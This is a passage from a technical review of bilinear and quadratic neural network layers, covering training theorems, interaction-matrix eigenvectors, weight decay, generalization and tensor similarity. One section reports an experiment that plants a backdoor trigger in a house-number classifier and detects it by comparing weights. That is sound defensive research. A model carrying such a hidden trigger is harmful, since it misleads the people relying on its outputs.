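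*Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) comes closest to a training theorem for a whole block. The model has an MLP followed by linear attention, and each task is a different linear combination of the same unknown nonlinear features. Kim and Suzuki prove that every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle, and that gradient flow almost always avoids the saddles.

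The proof assumes that the MLP is infinitely wide, the prompt is infinitely long, and the attention weights reach their optimum instantly whenever the MLP changes. Infinite width plays a similar role to the d(d+1)/2 hidden units in the guarantee for many-output quadratic layers, since it ensures that the network always has enough units to keep improving. The MLP also uses ordinary units with an activation function, not bilinear units with two separate weight vectors. The optimality result of Sun and colleagues covers a finite number of bilinear units, but not gradient descent.

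### The parts of a transformer that theorems cover

| Part of a working transformer | Closest result | What that result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training succeeds for certain deep quadratic networks with skip connections | attention |
| Normalization between layers | none of the theorems discussed here | |
| Cross-entropy loss | Morwani and colleagues derive the solution for modular addition in the limit of a small penalty | attention, further layers, proof that training gets there |
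| Token data | the same theorem, for one-hot numbers and the complete addition table | text |
| Softmax attention | *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* proves convergence for long prompts | MLPs, nonlinear tasks |
| Several heads, separate queries and keys | Zhang and colleagues describe the training path for linear attention | softmax, MLPs |
| Attention and an MLP trained together | Kim and Suzuki prove a benign landscape | finite width, finite prompts, bilinear units |

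Sun and colleagues also include residual connections in their bilinear transformer, but only in results about existence and optimality. Their model has no normalization, and they use squared loss and Gaussian inputs.

A theorem for a trained bilinear transformer would have to treat attention, MLPs, normalization and weight decay together, because a guarantee for one part can fail when another is added. For example, the landscape guarantee for one-output bilinear layers fails under weight decay.

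## What trained bilinear models show, set against the theory

No theorem covers the training of a whole bilinear transformer, so most of what researchers know about trained ones, including that they train well, comes from experiments. Riggs's models with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more data than the standard version to reach the same loss. Because the comparison had flaws, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better.

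Supporters of bilinear models make four claims about interpreting them: that the weights give an exact account of each layer, that the interaction matrices are close to low rank, that separate training runs learn the same thing, and that an analysis of the weights holds beyond the training data. The first claim follows from algebra alone, but the other three do not.

### An exact account of a layer

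Because of the layer's architecture, the interaction matrices describe a bilinear layer exactly, whatever its weights or training data. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that no tensor describes a layer with a nonlinear activation in this way. One can still stack the three weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a single array, but the array does not act on the input as a tensor. Most deployed models use gated activations, and the survey concludes that getting a bilinear MLP requires training the model from scratch.

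Pearce and colleagues had already found a partial way around this. The Swish function in SwiGLU is u·sigmoid(βu), where β is a constant. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the hidden unit computes exactly ½uv. They lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, during 120 million tokens of further training, then trained it for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy that kept its activation, and the gap was still closing. Analyzing the weights then explains the converted model, which may work differently from the original.

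An exact account can also be very long. In the smallest language model studied, a sparse autoencoder represents each 512-entry vector with 2,048 features, so every output feature has about 2.1 million pairs of input features. At most 30 input features are active at once, so at most 465 pairs contribute to any one output.

Some pairs of features may never contribute to the output, even though their interactions can be large. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three features, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If the layer squares the first feature, S has a 1 in its upper left entry and zeros elsewhere. The interaction between the first and third features is then 0.71, even if the two never occur together. The layer cannot set every interaction separately because it has more features than dimensions. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny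 language model* examines this problem in an ordinary transformer, where large weights can connect components that never interact on real text. An analyst therefore needs some knowledge of the data to tell which of the exact interactions matter.

### How close to low rank the matrices are

Pearce and colleagues tested whether interaction matrices are close to low rank in three language models with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. For each output feature, they kept only the interaction matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and compared the resulting approximation with the feature's actual activation. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. They computed these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, because correlations are generally lower when inactive cases are included.

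These correlations are high for so few eigenvectors, but they do not show that the matrices have low rank. For example, a matrix with 512 inputs, one eigenvalue of 1 and 511 eigenvalues of 0.05 has full rank, and its small eigenvalues add up to 25.6. Yet with Gaussian inputs, the top eigenvector's contribution has a correlation of 0.66 with the full output.

The result also depends on which output directions the analyst chooses. For an output direction u, the interaction matrix is

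Σₖ (u·pₖ) · ½(lₖrₖᵀ + rₖlₖᵀ),

where pₖ again holds the output weights of hidden unit k. A random direction overlaps with nearly all of the hidden units, so its matrix mixes nearly all of them. To get a low-rank matrix, the analyst needs a direction that overlaps strongly with only a few units, or with units that share input directions.

An experiment in the appendix shows how much this matters. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, each for twice as long as the previous one, and approximated the features with two eigenvectors:

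| Training time of the autoencoder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bilinear layer was identical in all five cases. Training the autoencoder longer hardly improved it by the usual measures, but more than tripled the correlation. This could be good news, because the better features are simpler. It also means that how close the interaction matrices are to low rank depends on both the layer and the autoencoder, while the theory of quadratic networks covers only the layer.

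The best worked example is a negation feature in the smallest model. It activates on words like "not" and "never" when the context is negative, and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two eigenvalues far outside the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. Pearce and colleagues compare the mechanism to an AND gate because features for negation and for negative sentiment interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves.

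A single bilinear unit produces two eigenvalues of opposite sign. The values 0.62 and −0.66 correspond to a unit with strength 1.28 and with l and r almost perpendicular. The approximation is therefore one product of two separate quantities, which fits the description of the mechanism. Its correlation with the feature's activation is 0.66, and 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit.

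Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, a puzzle by Stephen Casper in which a network labels an image of a digit as true if it closely resembles one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. They could not analyse Casper's network with their method, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. It had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden target. This is close to the teacher–student setting with a one-unit teacher, because (v·x)² is large both when x resembles v and when it resembles −v. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images. They disappeared with stronger regularization, much as noisy eigenvalues below the threshold disappear in the theory of weight decay.

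### Weight decay and input noise

With fixed output weights, weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm of S and removes small eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues trained all three matrices with weight decay, so the theorem does not apply directly. We can still compare their results with the prediction that weight decay lowers the rank.

To count eigenvalues without having to decide which ones are negligible, they used

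(Σᵢ|λᵢ|)² / Σᵢλᵢ²,

which equals r when r eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. In their image classifiers, stronger weight decay lowered this count and had little effect on the eigenvectors. Thresholding does the same: in the earlier example, where it turns eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0.2 into 2.5, 0.5 and 0, the count falls from 1.76 to 1.38.

The agreement is only qualitative. The optimizer was AdamW, which does not minimize the loss plus a penalty. The image models trained for 20 to 100 epochs, which is too short for weight decay alone to bring unused directions close to zero. With their settings, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 74 percent of its initial size in 20 epochs and 22 percent in 100. For the language models, Pearce and colleagues report no comparison of weight decay strengths.

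The evidence on input noise is contradictory. They write in the main text that adding more Gaussian noise to the training images lowers the rank, but their measurements in the appendix show that it increases the number of important eigenvectors. The theory favours the measurements. Suppose the noise has variance σ² in every input direction and the loss is squared error. Averaging over the noise shifts the prediction by σ² tr S, which a bias can cancel, and adds the penalty

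4σ² E‖Sx‖² + 2σ⁴‖S‖²_F.

Both terms penalize the eigenvalues' squares instead of their absolute values. Such a penalty is smaller for two eigenvalues of 1 than for a single eigenvalue of 2, so it doesn't tend to remove directions. The first term also shrinks S most along directions where the inputs vary a lot. If the largest eigenvalues lie there, the spectrum becomes flatter and the count rises. The image models were trained on a classification loss, so this calculation is only a guide.

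Noise raised the rank but made the eigenvectors easier to interpret by eye. Without it, they were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and with it they looked more like strokes and digits. Shifting the training images at random also raised the rank, because the same pattern then appeared in several eigenvectors at different positions.

For the image models, truncation gives stronger evidence than the counts do. Pearce and colleagues kept only a handful of eigenvectors per digit and lost about 0.01 percent in accuracy, so the rest contribute very little to accuracy on test images.

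### What separate runs have in common

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, five times at each of several sizes. The top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. Two random directions in the space of 784 pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so the agreement is not due to chance. It is still incomplete, since the eigenvectors differ by angles of 26 to 37 degrees.

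The theory would explain this agreement if the data determine S and training reaches the global minimum, because every run should then find the same matrix. MNIST's 60,000 training images are too few to determine S on their own, since an interaction matrix over 784 pixels has 307,720 free entries. Noise could make up the difference if training draws new noise every time it uses an image, because 20 epochs then provide 1.2 million different inputs, enough to constrain every entry.

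Even then, the ten matrices of a digit classifier are not unique. Adding the same matrix to all ten shifts every score for a given input by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Weight decay can remove this ambiguity, but no theorem guarantees that training reaches the same minimum when several outputs share a limited number of hidden units. The agreement between runs is therefore an experimental result, and the theory makes it plausible but does not predict the values of 0.8 or 0.9.

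Comparing eigenvectors can also make two runs look more different than they are. Suppose one run learns the matrix diag(1, 0.9) and another learns the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but their top eigenvectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.85, because when two eigenvalues are close, a small change to the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors a lot. The comparison can also make runs look more alike than they are, since two runs can share a top eigenvector and differ in everything else.

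*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a related method to find quadratic features in the activations of language models. The individual input directions differed between runs, but the subspace they span was stable. This is expected, because u² + v² stays the same when u and v rotate within their plane. The paper also reports that structures needing more than one direction are common in these activations. If so, it is probably better to compare subspaces between runs than single eigenvectors, unless several outputs together fix the directions, as uniqueness results for tensors sometimes guarantee.

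### Right answers on unfamiliar inputs

"Holds beyond the training data" can refer to what a bilinear layer outputs or to whether that output is correct. The layer's output on any input follows algebraically from its weights. Whether the output is correct on inputs unlike the training data is a question for learning theory.

Pearce and colleagues demonstrated the first meaning with adversarial masks, patterns that make a classifier mistake one digit for another when added to an image. They computed the masks from the eigenvectors, without running the model. For a classifier trained without noise, they restricted the mask to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images. It still caused more errors than randomly rearranged masks did. The weights were therefore enough to predict correctly that the model would make errors on these unusual inputs.

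The second meaning is the subject of Xu, Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification*. Because quadratic networks are not identifiable, no amount of data can reveal the true weights. The data can still reveal the function, which they call function identification. Their theorem assumes that a quadratic network with matrix S* and output weights of +1 produced the labels, possibly with bounded noise, and that inputs and weights are bounded. The main condition is that for some positive number α,

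E[(xᵀΔx)²] ≥ α‖Δ‖²_F for every symmetric matrix Δ,

where the average is over the training distribution. In other words, every possible error in S has to show up in the training distribution.

The argument then takes two steps. Let Δ = S − S*, and suppose the average squared error on the training distribution is ε. By the condition, ‖Δ‖²_F is at most ε/α. And since |xᵀΔx| is never larger than ‖Δ‖_F‖x‖², the squared error on any input x is at most

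‖x‖⁴ε/α.

This holds for inputs that never occur in training. Xu and colleagues also prove that every local minimum of the training loss is global, and they bound ε in terms of the number of examples. Halving the bound on the prediction error takes about sixteen times as much data.

The result applies to bandit problems, where a learner chooses its own inputs to maximize a reward, which soon takes it outside the distribution it trained on. A version of the result also holds for certain ReLU networks whose weight vectors have length 1 and are well separated. Function identification therefore does not strictly require a polynomial architecture, although one makes the proof much shorter.

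For independent inputs with variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the earlier formula for the average loss gives α as the smaller of κ − 1 and 2. Uniform inputs have α = 0.8. Inputs that are always 1 or −1 have α = 0, because x₁² and x₂² are always equal.

Text is probably much worse in this respect, because some features almost never occur together. Suppose two features with strength 1 are active together once in a million tokens, and the model gets only their interaction wrong. Its average squared error can then be 0.0001 even if its squared error is 100 when they occur together. If they never occur together, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for that pair. Unfamiliar combinations of familiar features are the very cases where one would want a guarantee. The assumption of a quadratic teacher is another obstacle, as it was for the other theorems.

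### Comparing whole functions

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity as a way to compare two polynomial models from their weights alone. For two one-output layers without biases and with matrices S and T, it is

(2⟨S, T⟩ + tr S · tr T) / √((2‖S‖²_F + (tr S)²)(2‖T‖²_F + (tr T)²)).

The numerator is the average product of the two outputs when the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the denominator rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. The similarity is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other, and reordering the hidden units does not change it. The functions x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 1/3, which is positive because neither function is ever negative. The two nearly equal matrices from the comparison of runs have a similarity of 0.997.

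In deeper models the full tensor is too large to write down, so the method works through the layers one at a time and symmetrizes each layer's tensor separately. A similarity of 1 still implies that the functions match, but matching functions can now have a similarity below 1. For example, Usevich and colleagues give two networks that both compute the pair of outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)², but through different intermediate steps. Multiplying out their tensors with this layer-by-layer rule gives a similarity of 0.41, even though the networks agree on every input.

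Tensor similarity needs no dataset, but it assumes an input distribution. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters by training small bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The models learned never to choose that number, so many of their weights had no influence on the answer.

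The sparsest distribution in the test produced zeros 75 percent of the time. That is much less sparse than features active in 1 percent of cases, where the Gaussian formula can underestimate an error a hundredfold, so the correlations above 0.9 are weak evidence about language models. On distributions symmetric around zero, accuracy never got much above 50 percent, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

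### What tensor similarity detected

The clearest demonstration involves a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's answer when a trigger is present. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer to recognize house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10 percent of the images and the label 9 on all of those. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81 percent. They measured how sharply each method separates checkpoints from before and after the change, as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them:

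| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity found the change without the trigger and traced it to the correct output. It did not reveal what the trigger looks like, and it needed a checkpoint from before the attack.

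In a related experiment, the researchers computed the difference between one model's tensors before and after it learned the digit 9, then compared this difference with a second model from another random start. The similarity fell when the second model forgot the digit and recovered when it relearned it. The two runs had therefore learned at least partly the same function for the digit.

The modular-addition experiment used p = 113 and one bilinear layer with 64 hidden units, trained on 60 percent of the pairs. The checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the random start, memorization and the final solution. The function kept changing after test accuracy had jumped to 100 percent, and the Fourier frequencies settled only near the end of training. These results confirm that the metric follows a known process. The network is too narrow to test the margin theorem, which requires 448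 units and predicts that all 56 frequencies appear. At three units per frequency, 64 units could hold only 21 of them.

The largest test used their 2.9-million-parameter attention-only language model. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions, whereas the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. It is unknown what changed in the model at those transitions. Because the method symmetrizes layer by layer, some of the structure could come from changes in the intermediate steps that did not affect the function the model computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give more thorough evidence that the method detects changes than that it identifies which components caused them.

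### Structure without meaning

None of these results establishes that an eigenvector represents one concept. Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be hardest to interpret when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and concepts do not. They suggest decomposing the tensor into sparse components that need not be perpendicular. Showing that those components mean anything would still take a separate argument or an experiment.

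The most telling counter-evidence is a 2026 report from Riggs, a supporter of the architecture and a senior author of the work on tensor similarity. Riggs had so far been unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 120 million parameters, and still found it very hard to reverse-engineer a language task despite the architecture's advantages. The negation circuit is consistent with this because it is one selected feature in one layer of a smaller model.

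Riggs argues instead that if researchers cannot explain a model whose every layer they can write down exactly, the obstacle is their own understanding of what an explanation should look like, and it is better to work on that problem in a model that is easy to analyse. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly defend polynomial models as test beds that would be worth having even if they never matched standard architectures at scale. This is a reasonable case for studying them, but it is less clear how much of what researchers learn would carry over, because an explanation that relies on exact interaction matrices has no direct counterpart in a model with SwiGLU and softmax.
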